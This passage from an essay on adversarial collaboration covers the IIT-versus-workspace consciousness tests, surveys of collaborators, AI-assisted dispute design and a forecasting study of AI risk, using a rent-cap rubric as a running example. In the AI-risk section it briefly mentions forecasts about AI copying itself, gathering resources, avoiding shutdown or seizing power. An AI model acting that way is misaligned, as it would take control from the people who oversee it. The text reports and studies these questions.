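Dehaene makes a similar complaint about IIT. He notes that nobody measured phi and that any physiologist would have expected the visual regions to stay active while an image is on screen. His own theory also predicts this activity, but treats it as unconscious. The philosopher Ned Block also pointed out in New York that evidence linking consciousness to the back of the brain supports several theories, not IIT specifically. The psychologist Olivia Carter, quoted in Quanta Magazine, doubts that the two theories address the same thing, since IIT concerns the content of experience and workspace theory is closer to a theory of attention and working memory.

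The organisers accept part of this. Ferrante and colleagues say that the core of either theory is hard to test directly, but that current methods can test each theory's claims about brain regions. They acknowledge that a theorist could respond to a failed prediction by changing the claim about regions and keeping the core. They therefore gave more weight to predictions closer to the core. They also argue that the failure of IIT's prediction about regions acting in step counts against IIT in particular, because few other theories share that prediction.

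That reply works for some of the predictions. Workspace theory needs to explain how the brain registers that an image has gone, and without the second response it has no explanation. But the reply doesn't work for the prediction about where brain activity reveals what a person sees. That prediction was critical for workspace theory but not for IIT, and the protocol calls IIT's claim about the back of the brain an "auxiliary prediction". IIT's defenders could therefore gain a good deal if that prediction succeeded and lose little if it failed, which supports Dehaene's complaint that IIT had easier tests to pass.

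How much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory's core depends on how firmly the prediction follows from that core. Suppose a theorist is 80% confident in the core before the test, and the prediction then fails. If the core is true and the prediction follows from it, the prediction had a 10% chance of failing. In every other case it had a 50% chance.

- If the theorist was 95% sure that the prediction followed from the core, the core made this failure likely to degree 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.12. Confidence in the core should fall to (0.8 × 0.12) / (0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 49%.
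- If the theorist was only 20% sure, the figure is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42, and confidence should fall only to about 77%.

After the failure, almost any theorist will be tempted to say the link was always weak. Asking for that second percentage before the experiment would make that claim harder to make.

### Assumptions that can absorb a failure

A theory of consciousness predicts brain recordings only when combined with further claims, which philosophers call auxiliary assumptions. IIT's prediction about synchrony between brain regions, for example, depends on the assumption that causal links between neurons appear as shared high-frequency rhythms. When a prediction fails, a defender can give up an assumption like this and keep the theory.

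Boly, Koch and Tononi suggest several such explanations. The rhythm might have a lower frequency, 12 electrodes may have been too few, and small eye movements may have shifted the image onto different neurons. They also object that the team relaxed a registered rule about which electrodes to include. Ferrante and colleagues answer some of these points with data. They found shared rhythms at lower frequencies, but these lasted less than 0.75 seconds and mostly reflected the initial response to the image. A stricter electrode rule gave similar results. The small number of electrodes remains a reasonable explanation.

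Dehaene's main explanation is that participants briefly noticed each image and then thought about something else, so they never consciously registered its disappearance. This has some basis in the protocol that he and the other theorists signed, which says that a second response should occur "if this offset is consciously detected" and that the workspace is free for other thoughts between changes. But the protocol also assumes that participants would experience each image for as long as it was on screen, and it describes the orientation of the images as clearly seen, whereas Dehaene now doubts that participants were ever aware of it. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed that people had been conscious of the images, but did not show for how long.

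The agreed test therefore depended on participants noticing the images disappear, which nobody measured. The missing response could mean that the theory is wrong or that participants did not notice. Although both sides had approved the wording, Dehaene could still defend the theory with the second explanation.

The organisers do not think such explanations make the exercise pointless. They follow the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists may protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it, but should judge those adjustments by whether they lead to successful new predictions. Melloni told Quanta Magazine that a theory "dies" over time if its defenders only ever explain failures away. By this standard, both sides have at least offered something to test. Dehaene proposes making the disappearance more interesting, for example by having an object slide behind a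 screen, and asking people how long they stayed aware of it. Boly and her colleagues want many more electrodes in the early visual areas. If the second response is still missing when people demonstrably notice the object vanish, Dehaene will need a new explanation, which will be less convincing than his current one.

Lakatos, however, set no deadline for giving up a theory. The organisers declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Scientists can wait years for a theory to decline, but a council voting on rent caps next month cannot wait that long.

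### Joint tests in 2026

Newer collaborations are testing claims that a theory's defenders would find harder to give up. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Koch and Tononi, describes experiments on monkeys and mice in which researchers can interfere with the prefrontal cortex as well as record from it. IIT's defenders have said in print that people would still experience faces if someone switched off their prefrontal cortex, while workspace theory treats that region as essential, so the experiments come much closer to testing a point that could decide between the theories. But animals cannot say what they experience, and the two sides may end up disagreeing about what the animals experienced instead.

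A separate project tests IIT against theories that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, published in January 2026, uses the blind spot, a small gap in each eye's field of view where the eye has no light receptors. IIT predicts that differences in how neurons are connected will distort a person's sense of space there, even where the neurons are inactive. Few other theories predict this. The theorists have registered their predictions, and the researchers will use Bayesian methods to combine results from several experiments and compare the theories. Ferrante and colleagues had asked for a quantitative way to combine evidence, because they had none for weighing a success on one prediction against a failure on another.

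Assessments of the first study differ on what went wrong. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (October 2026) puts more of the blame on the measurements than on the theories, since rival theories often predict the same brain signals. Highfield (2026) reports in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* that the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, who both signed the letter against IIT, argued in *Neuron* that grand theories of consciousness have not proved their worth. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) instead blames the widespread assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. The joint study made a similar assumption, that people kept experiencing each image until it disappeared. As in the income study, both sides had accepted the assumption.

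### Criteria that neither side needs

Two evaluators who negotiate a rubric for a memo on rent caps can easily make the same mistake. They will quickly agree that the memo should be clear, name its sources and get the vacancy rate right. But the supporter's case depends on whether caps keep tenants in their homes, and the opponent's case depends on whether caps discourage building. A memo could get full marks on the agreed criteria without addressing either question.

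Such a rubric would also make the evaluators look less biased than they are. Suppose a memo recommends a cap, and both evaluators give it 8 out of 10 for clarity, but the supporter gives it 7 for its treatment of construction and the opponent gives it 3. If clarity has 75% of the weight, the totals are 7.75 and 6.75, a difference of one point. If clarity has 25%, the totals are 7.25 and 4.25, a difference of three. The evaluators' judgments are the same in both cases, so an agreement gap can shrink just because the rubric gives most of the weight to things that nobody disputes.

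Before seeing any memo, each evaluator could say which criteria would make them give a low overall score to a memo whose recommendation they support. If the supporter of caps would never do so because a memo treated construction poorly, then agreeing to include that criterion was no concession. The evaluators should also check that any condition attached to a criterion is specific. If the opponent insists that evidence from other cities counts only where few flats were empty, the evaluators have to put a maximum vacancy rate in the rubric and name who will look up the actual rate. Otherwise the opponent can decide whether the condition holds after seeing the memo's recommendation.

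## The Pennsylvania project: participants' reports and a dispute organised with AI

The psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock run the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania, which focuses on questions that matter for policy and on which both sides have become entrenched. They have helped scholars start new adversarial collaborations and surveyed participants in earlier ones. The survey is useful because a few well-known cases cannot show how these collaborations usually turn out.

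Participants follow Kahneman's rules, and each also checks that the other's hypotheses could be proved wrong and that the other's conclusions match the findings. According to the project's *Announcements*, it gave awards in 2023 and 2024 to two pairs of early-career researchers who disagree, one about implicit bias and the other about intellectual humility and conspiracy theories. Clark and Tetlock expect such teams to advance debates faster than the usual exchange of rival papers. But in slides for the American Society for Nutrition (2022), Clark warned that individual projects take more time and are more likely to derail.

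Their own experiments suggest why an opponent's check is useful. In *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*, Clark, Kerry and colleagues (2025) showed people research abstracts that were identical except for how morally welcome the conclusion was. Across five experiments with 7,040 participants, those offended by the conclusion were more likely to dismiss the writing as incomprehensible. They also made contradictory complaints, for example that the samples were too small and that anecdotes are more informative than data.

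This is a problem for anyone who hopes to start a rubric with seemingly uncontroversial criteria such as clarity, because an opponent of rent caps may find a paragraph harder to follow if it supports them. The effect may be weaker for rent caps than in these experiments, which used conclusions meant to offend more people than rent caps do.

### Are conservatives more rigid than liberals?

One of the project's disputes shows how much an answer can depend on the exact question. Some psychologists think conservatives cling to their beliefs more than liberals do. Others think the two sides are equally rigid, or that people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested all three views in two pre-registered studies with 6,181 people in the United States, reported in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*.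 They defined rigidity as failing to revise beliefs in line with evidence.

The results gave each view some support. Conservatives were slightly more rigid than liberals overall, and so were people with socially conservative views. Economic conservatism was generally unrelated to rigidity, as the second view would predict. In the first study, extremism was linked to greater rigidity on only one of the three measures of extremism, but in the second study it was linked on all three.

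The joint team reported the results for all the measures and how small the effects were, whereas a researcher working alone could have reported only the measure that suited a favoured theory. The gap in rigidity between conservatives and liberals was about 0.05 standard deviations. If rigidity follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Bowes and colleagues concluded that broad claims of a strong link between ideology and rigidity are probably unwarranted.

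With thousands of participants, researchers can distinguish even a gap this small from zero. If opponents agree only to test whether a difference exists, one side may therefore win on a result that means very little, so they should also agree on how large the difference has to be. The two rent evaluators might settle on "building permits fall after a cap" as a crux and then discover that one of them had 2% in mind and the other 20%.

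### What participants said afterwards

Kahneman believed that people hardly ever change their minds about anything important. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed people who had taken part in such collaborations. In 2022 they searched for published collaborations, added others that colleagues recommended, and wrote to all 87 people involved in 18 projects, including the studies of goal setting and of Linda. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied, of whom three had been arbiters and the rest adversaries.

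When participants were asked whether their beliefs had changed, ten (about 34%) reported some change, seven (24%) reported none, and twelve (41%) gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some of the twelve said that the collaboration had shown when each side's theory holds. One objected to the question, saying that scientists' priors are irrelevant to science.

Even the 34% may overstate how many people changed their own minds. The question was whether "either of you" had shifted, so a respondent could answer yes when only the opponent had moved. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. Nobody said the results favoured the other side.

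This could have innocent explanations. One person who had arbitrated several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not justified doing so, because they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated. People whose theories did well may also have been more willing to answer the survey. But Isch and colleagues think motivated reasoning may have persisted during the collaborations too. They cannot distinguish these explanations because they asked participants to recall their earlier beliefs and had no record of them. An update statement from each participant at the start would have recorded those beliefs and how far the participant expected to move.

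The participants were much more positive about the work itself. Most found it harder than an ordinary project, largely because they had to discuss every choice of method at length. But most also thought the result was better than their other research, and nobody thought it was worse. Some noticed how arbitrary their routine decisions were when they had to justify them to an opponent. Several became more sceptical of the published literature because they had seen how easily a design can favour one conclusion.

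Serious conflict was rare, perhaps because the arbiters worked to prevent it. They paused heated meetings, and some negotiated with each side in separate email threads. One analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which. Similarly, a neutral scorer could judge the rent memo on the factual criteria from an extract that leaves out the recommendation. The scorer could still check whether a cited vacancy rate is correct, or whether two cities are similar enough under the agreed definition.

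### The collaborations that fell apart

Of the 29 respondents, 27 said they would take part in another adversarial collaboration, although nine of those were hesitant and would want the right opponent or question. The figure is less impressive because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Isch and colleagues had found one such project, whose members gave up on a joint article and published separately.

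Because 58 people did not respond, the share of everyone contacted who would take part again could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the 58 would, to 98%, if all of them would. That range excludes people whose collaborations collapsed without leaving a publication for the researchers to find. Clark and Tetlock also have a stake in the answer, since they promote the method and Clark worked on two of the listed projects, one of them with Tetlock.

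In a blog post of February 2021, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says his experience of adversarial collaboration has been mostly positive. He wrote a book with a psychologist whose methods he doubted. He also worked with two colleagues on whether teaching students about the ethics of eating meat would change what they bought on campus. The colleagues expected it would, and he did not. But two of his other collaborations failed early.

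In one of them, Schwitzgebel thought he and his opponent had agreed to discard a test from one of the opponent's unpublished studies, and they began trying alternatives. The opponent kept collecting data for the old study without telling him. With the extra data, the result crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance, a journal quickly accepted it, and the opponent no longer saw any need for further evidence. Anyone who keeps adding data until the result reaches the threshold will find an effect by chance more often than the threshold implies. This is only Schwitzgebel's side, but on his account the opponent could leave the collaboration because they had never settled which data would count.

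In the other failure, three people slowly discovered that the general approach one of them preferred would never satisfy the other two. They were expected to disagree about the answer, but they also disagreed about what would be a good test.

Schwitzgebel's main advice is to pick a partner who states their real reasons for a belief. Some people argue like lawyers, producing a new reason whenever an opponent defeats one, so a test of any single reason can't change their minds. Survey respondents also recommended choosing opponents carefully. This is sensible advice for finishing a project, but if researchers invite only open-minded opponents and only patient ones stay, successful collaborations are poor evidence of how the method would work for people who are neither.

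An experiment on rubrics would face the same problem. Suppose 20 pairs of evaluators disagree about rent caps, and the agreement gap is 1 point in ten pairs and 3 points in the other ten, so the average is 2. If negotiating a rubric has no effect on anyone's ratings, but the ten more divided pairs quarrel and drop out, the average gap among those who finish is 1 point, and the rubric seems to have halved the bias. To avoid this, the experimenters would have to collect ratings from every pair that started, including those that never agreed on a rubric.

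Isch and colleagues suggest that if the leading figures in a dispute refuse to take part, recruiting less prominent supporters of the same view is a partial solution. A council could do this too. A campaigner who wrote a pamphlet against rent caps has more to lose from conceding a point than a housing economist who merely agrees with the pamphlet. But the economist's consent to a rubric will not bind the campaigner, who may be the person the council most needs to convince.

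### Why faces seem more numerous than they are

A lack of common ground can end a collaboration before it produces anything, so help with finding it would be valuable. In June 2026 Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, including Clark and Tetlock, reported in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* that they had used large language models for this purpose in a dispute about how people estimate the share of a minority in a crowd of faces. The first author, Barbara Mellers, had been the arbiter in the dispute about Linda.

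The dispute began in 2022 with *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, by Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues. Using 12 experiments with 942 participants, they argued that people notice what is uncommon and therefore overestimate how many members of a minority they have seen. This general claim was hardly controversial, since people also overestimate the number of blue marbles when most are red. The dispute was over one experiment in which White Americans looked at displays of Black and White faces. Participants overestimated the share of Black faces when it was 25% by more than they overestimated the share of White faces when it was 25%. Kardosh and colleagues attributed the difference to Black people also being a minority in American society.

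Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues, in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, had a simpler explanation. The faces had appeared on a white background, which makes darker faces easier to see. They repeated the experiment with 199 people, using a white background for some and a black one for others, and found that changing the background could reverse the difference. They then tested 195 more people with dark and light grey discs instead of faces. The same pattern appeared, even though the discs had no social identity.

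Kardosh and her colleagues published a reply, but the disagreement continued. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (February 2026), Kardosh and Sklar still cited the disputed experiment and a pre-registered replication of it as evidence for their view.

### What the models did and what people did

Mellers and colleagues used language models to extract and organise the two camps' competing claims. This helped the team see that the camps mainly disagreed about whether people overestimate a minority in a display even more when it is also a minority in their own community. The team also used the models to draft experiments. The human collaborators refined these into two pre-registered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities.

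An invented example shows why varying both matters. Suppose people overestimate any minority in a display by 5 percentage points, plus 6 points if its faces are dark against a white background and 4 if the group is also a minority where they live.

| Minority in the display | People in a mostly White community | People in a mostly Black community |
|---|---|---|
| Black faces | 5 + 6 + 4 = 15 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
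| White faces | 5 | 5 + 4 = 9 |

The 2022 experiment corresponds to the middle column alone, where the difference is 10 points and nobody can tell how much of it is visual. With both columns, researchers can average the two cases in which the faces also belong to a local minority (15 and 9, which average 12) and the two in which they do not (11 and 5, which average 8). The 4-point difference between these averages is the social effect, because dark faces appear once in each.

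In the actual experiments, participants again exaggerated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the faces belonged to a minority in their own community, as Kardosh's camp had said they would. After the two camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the key hypotheses moved closer together.

Under Bayes' rule, the two sides should move closer together here, with the doubters moving most. Suppose one researcher is 90% confident in the social effect and another 30%, and they agree that the observed result is four times as likely if the effect exists. The first should rise to about 97% and the second to about 63%, which shrinks the difference between them from 60 points to 34. If they had instead met at 60%, the first researcher would have lost confidence after a favourable result, and their agreement would have been a polite compromise that drew little on the data. A report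 of convergence is therefore most useful when it includes each side's starting and final figures.

The critics' original position also made agreement easier. Gayet and colleagues had argued only that the 2022 experiment could not establish a social effect, not that no such effect exists. They could therefore accept the new result without withdrawing anything in their letter, and their point about backgrounds still holds. Specialists and forecasters who disagreed about the risk from AI would have had to revise their views to agree, and neither group changed its long-term estimates.

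### Whether a model makes a fair organiser

Mellers and colleagues say they did not compare their procedure with an adversarial collaboration without AI. Their project illustrates the procedure, and it also had a good deal of human help. Of the article's 18 authors, seven had written the 2022 papers on one side or the other of the dispute. The remaining 11 included Mellers, Clark and Tetlock, who are about as experienced in running such projects as anyone. With those people's help, the two camps might have reached the same design without a language model.

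Still, the models did work that participants in the survey found slow. A model can list each side's claims and draft ten experiments in an afternoon. Opponents may also find it easier to criticise a draft that neither of them wrote, because neither one's pride is at stake. In Schwitzgebel's second failed project, a batch of drafts might have led to a test that all three could accept, or at least shown them sooner that no such test existed.

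Other researchers are trying to automate more of the process. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) describes a system in which language models each defend a theory, propose experiments and register predictions. After each result, the system updates its confidence in the theories, and the models criticise one another and may revise their secondary assumptions. So far, a known model of the mind simulates the participants. This makes the exercise easier than a real dispute, but it also lets researchers check whether the system finds the right answer.

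Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and so make the process seem fairer. Perceived fairness helps keep opponents in the collaboration, but a model can seem impartial and still favour one side. *MillStone* (2025) asked language models neutrally worded questions on contested issues and tested how human-written arguments changed their stance. Arguments could shift the models' stance on most issues, and an authoritative source could do so easily. In the dispute about faces, one camp had published an article with 12 experiments and the other a two-page letter. A model given both might favour the first camp's framing of the question simply because that camp wrote more.

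Research on a related use of AI suggests a similar risk. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study of the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements from people's individual opinions and revises them after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to human-written ones 56% of the time. They judged its statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but found no significant difference in how well they included the minority's. An AI that organises a dispute in this way could satisfy most participants without representing the minority, whose views a summary is most likely to neglect, any better than a human would.

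Adding a second model may not help much. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) compared people's and language models' errors on a task involving news headlines, using a statistic that is higher when two judges tend to make mistakes on the same items. This statistic averaged 0.39 for groups of people and 0.86 for groups of models. Averaging the models' answers therefore improved them only slightly and often amplified a shared bias.

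Opponents might also find a slanted proposal hard to resist. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, analysed 18,978 conversations and found AI systems more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Those systems were trying to persuade, which an organiser is not supposed to do, but their advantage seems to have come from the speed and quantity of the information they supplied. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A council that uses a model to organise a dispute could therefore limit the length of the model's proposals and give both evaluators several days to answer.

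Before the model proposes any criteria, each evaluator should also correct its account of their position, as Kahneman's rule about fair descriptions implies. That will catch an unfair description, but it may miss a choice of question that favours one side. "Do rent caps reduce building?" and "Do rent caps keep tenants in their homes?" are both fair questions, but a rubric based on only one of them will favour one of the evaluators. The council could run the model twice, once with the supporter's documents first and once with the opponent's, and ask the evaluators to discuss any criterion that appears on only one of the two resulting lists.

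When AI systems write both the memo and the draft rubric, both may leave out the same things if models tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if neither covers people who are still looking for a flat, the memo could get full marks, and comparing two models' lists would not reveal the gap. The evaluators should therefore write down their own criteria before they see the model's.

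## Forecasters and specialists on the risk from AI

Isch and colleagues had no record of what psychologists had believed before their collaborations began. The Forecasting Research Institute kept such a record when it ran an adversarial collaboration on the risk from AI in 2023. Each participant gave a probability that AI would cause a catastrophe this century and estimated how particular events would change that probability. After eight weeks of argument, the two sides' median forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 100.

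### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In 2022, the institute had held a larger tournament on threats to humanity. It brought together specialists and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, usually no more than a couple of years ahead. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some critics thought the participants had spent too little time on the arguments.

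*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up with fewer people and much more discussion. They also published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Their team included Philip Tetlock of the Pennsylvania project.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

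The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. Together with the organisers, participants produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. They then spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more.

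### Most of the movement came from the news

The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap narrowed slightly, but much of the change had little to do with the arguments.

In the concerned group, the same person gave the median forecast, the sixth highest of 11, at both the start and the end. This person lowered their forecast from 25% to 20% because influential people had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were reacting to it. If this person had ignored the news, the group's median would have stayed at 25%.

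Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three, including one who went from 60% to 30%, attributed the change to the political or public reaction to AI. A fourth had come to think, partly through the project's discussions, that AI might seize power without soon wiping out humanity. A fifth had found that humans' record of driving related species to extinction was less bleak than the participant had assumed, and the sixth gave no reason.

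Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One of the five who raised theirs had started at one in a hundred million. During a call, this sceptic guessed there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards. People who expect future evidence to raise their forecast should raise it now, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten.

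### How to score a crux

The project's method for scoring cruxes is based on the same principle, that a person's current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. This person thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and would lower the forecast to 6.2% if it did. If it doesn't happen, the forecast has to rise to (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.062) / 0.8, or 29.7%, for the weighted average of the two forecasts to stay at 25%. The organisers calculated participants' "if not" forecasts this way.

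The value of information is how much a person can expect to learn from the answer to a question. The measure builds on the log score, which gives forecasters the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. If the right probability is p and a forecaster says q, their expected loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Let U be the catastrophe and c the crux. P(U | c) is then the probability of catastrophe if the crux happens, and the value of information is:

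VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U))

With base-10 logarithms, which match the project's figures, a move from 25% to 6.2% scores 0.0536 and a move from 25% to 29.7% scores 0.0025. The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127.

That number can be compared with the value of the best possible question, which would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, that question would be worth 0.25 × log(1 / 0.25) + 0.75 × log(1 / 0.75), or 0.244. The crux in the example therefore provides about 5% of the information that question would. The median concerned participant could expect roughly the same percentage from their own most informative question, and the median sceptic could expect 9.5%.

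The logarithms give weight to changes in very small probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues think going from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than going from 15% to 18%. An event can still score badly if it is unlikely enough. For example, the median sceptic's forecast would have risen to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first, but the median sceptic gave that only a 0.25% chance.

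### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people can expect to be once they know the answer. The distance between two forecasts a and b is D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), and the measure is:

VOD = D now − (P(c) × D if c happens + P(not c) × D if it doesn't)

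The two people usually disagree about P(c), so the measure uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means the answer should bring the two people closer together, and a negative one means it should drive them further apart.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This was the most promising question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The table shows the pair with the median result, under the project's pseudonyms.

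| | Chance that evaluators find these abilities | Chance of catastrophe now | If they find them | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Difference in percentage points | 16.5 | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Their combined estimate for the crux is 22.2%. The distance D is 0.493 now, and would be 0.696 if evaluators found the abilities and 0.401 if they didn't. The expected distance is about 5% smaller than the present one. In percentage points, the expected gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, because they apply the percentage fall in D directly to the gap.)

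If evaluators found the abilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more, so they would disagree more than they do now. They would come closer only if evaluators found nothing, which is likelier, because Yael would then relax somewhat.

Even this small improvement depends on combining Yael's and Blake's estimates of how likely the discovery is. Using Yael's estimate of 31.5% alone, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, or 22.7 points, the same as today. This is because Yael can't expect to become less worried on average without contradicting their current estimate of the risk, and Blake's estimate of the risk hardly changes either way. The gap should shrink only if the discovery is less likely than Yael thinks. Blake does think it is less likely, but not by much.

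A strong crux needs two people who disagree sharply about what will happen but agree about what each outcome would imply for their dispute. Suppose a supporter of rent caps is 80% confident that they do more good than harm, and an opponent is 20% confident. The supporter sees a 20% chance that building permits will fall sharply after a cap, and the opponent sees an 80% chance. If permits do fall sharply, the supporter's confidence drops to 20% and the opponent's to 5%. If they don't, their confidence rises to 95% and 80%. In both cases, the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 15.

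The participants in the AI project had few questions like this. The years up to 2030 are a small part of the period up to 2100, and the sceptics' forecasts were so low that they had little reason to expect large changes. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%.

### The two sides wanted different evidence

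The questions from which one side could expect to learn the most were often of no use to the other. The table gives median answers for several of these questions. Its last two columns show how much the median participant could expect to learn from each, as a percentage of what an oracle would provide.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Chance of yes, concerned | Chance of yes, sceptics | Information, concerned | Information, sceptics |
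|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their forecast of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
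| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Each side's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, are close to the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that people whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only if surprising evidence had appeared, so the result may not reflect simple deference.

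But the two sides trusted different people. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven said the result would not change their view. The concerned group would worry much less if the researchers came to worry less, and somewhat more if they didn't. The second outcome was more likely, so the question was expected to widen the disagreement by about 10% for the median pair.

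With only 11 people in each group, most of the rankings could easily have come out differently. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new samples from their participants. The questions about each side's own experts stayed near the top, but the order of many others was mostly due to chance.

Evaluators can agree on a rubric and still have the same disagreement about whom to trust. The two rent evaluators might agree that a memo should reflect the views of leading economists, then discover that they have different economists in mind.

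### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the two sides had simply failed to understand each other. After the project, each group listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's position left out the argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

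Readers also disagreed about what the sceptics' resistance meant. One reader thought the concerned group's case was weaker because careful people had studied it for so long without being persuaded. Another replied that the organisers had chosen these people because they disagreed. That is a good objection, but it does not apply to the 2022 tournament, where the organisers had not chosen superforecasters for their scepticism and the arguments still had little effect. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that are usually settled within months, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to questions about 2100.

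A second possible explanation was that the sides expected different things to happen by 2030. They often did, but knowing the answer to any one question would remove only a small part of the disagreement. Participants did not say how they would react to several surprises at once, so the project's results don't show how much of the disagreement a combination of answers would remove.

Disagreement about the more distant future seems to matter more. Both sides thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software,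 and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI. It included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. These are the median forecasts, which need not add up to 100%:

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
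| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The two sides' forecasts are fairly close over 1,000 years, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is about timing. The broader definition also affects the gap, narrowing it as a ratio but widening it in percentage points. Before 2100, the concerned group's forecast for the broader set is less than five times the sceptics', compared with more than 100 times for existential catastrophe. The difference is about 27 percentage points for the broader set and 20 for existential catastrophe.

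Finally, the sides may differ in how they think about the future in general. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong in sequence before AI killed everyone. Concerned participants started from the fate of many large mammals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. This explanation has weaker support than the others because it comes from the organisers' reading of the discussions. One reader suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because they were predicting a break with history, which leaves few precedents to cite. Researchers would need to watch the same people argue about another topic to tell whether these differences reflect general habits of mind or responses to AI in particular.

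### Readers' objections to the definitions

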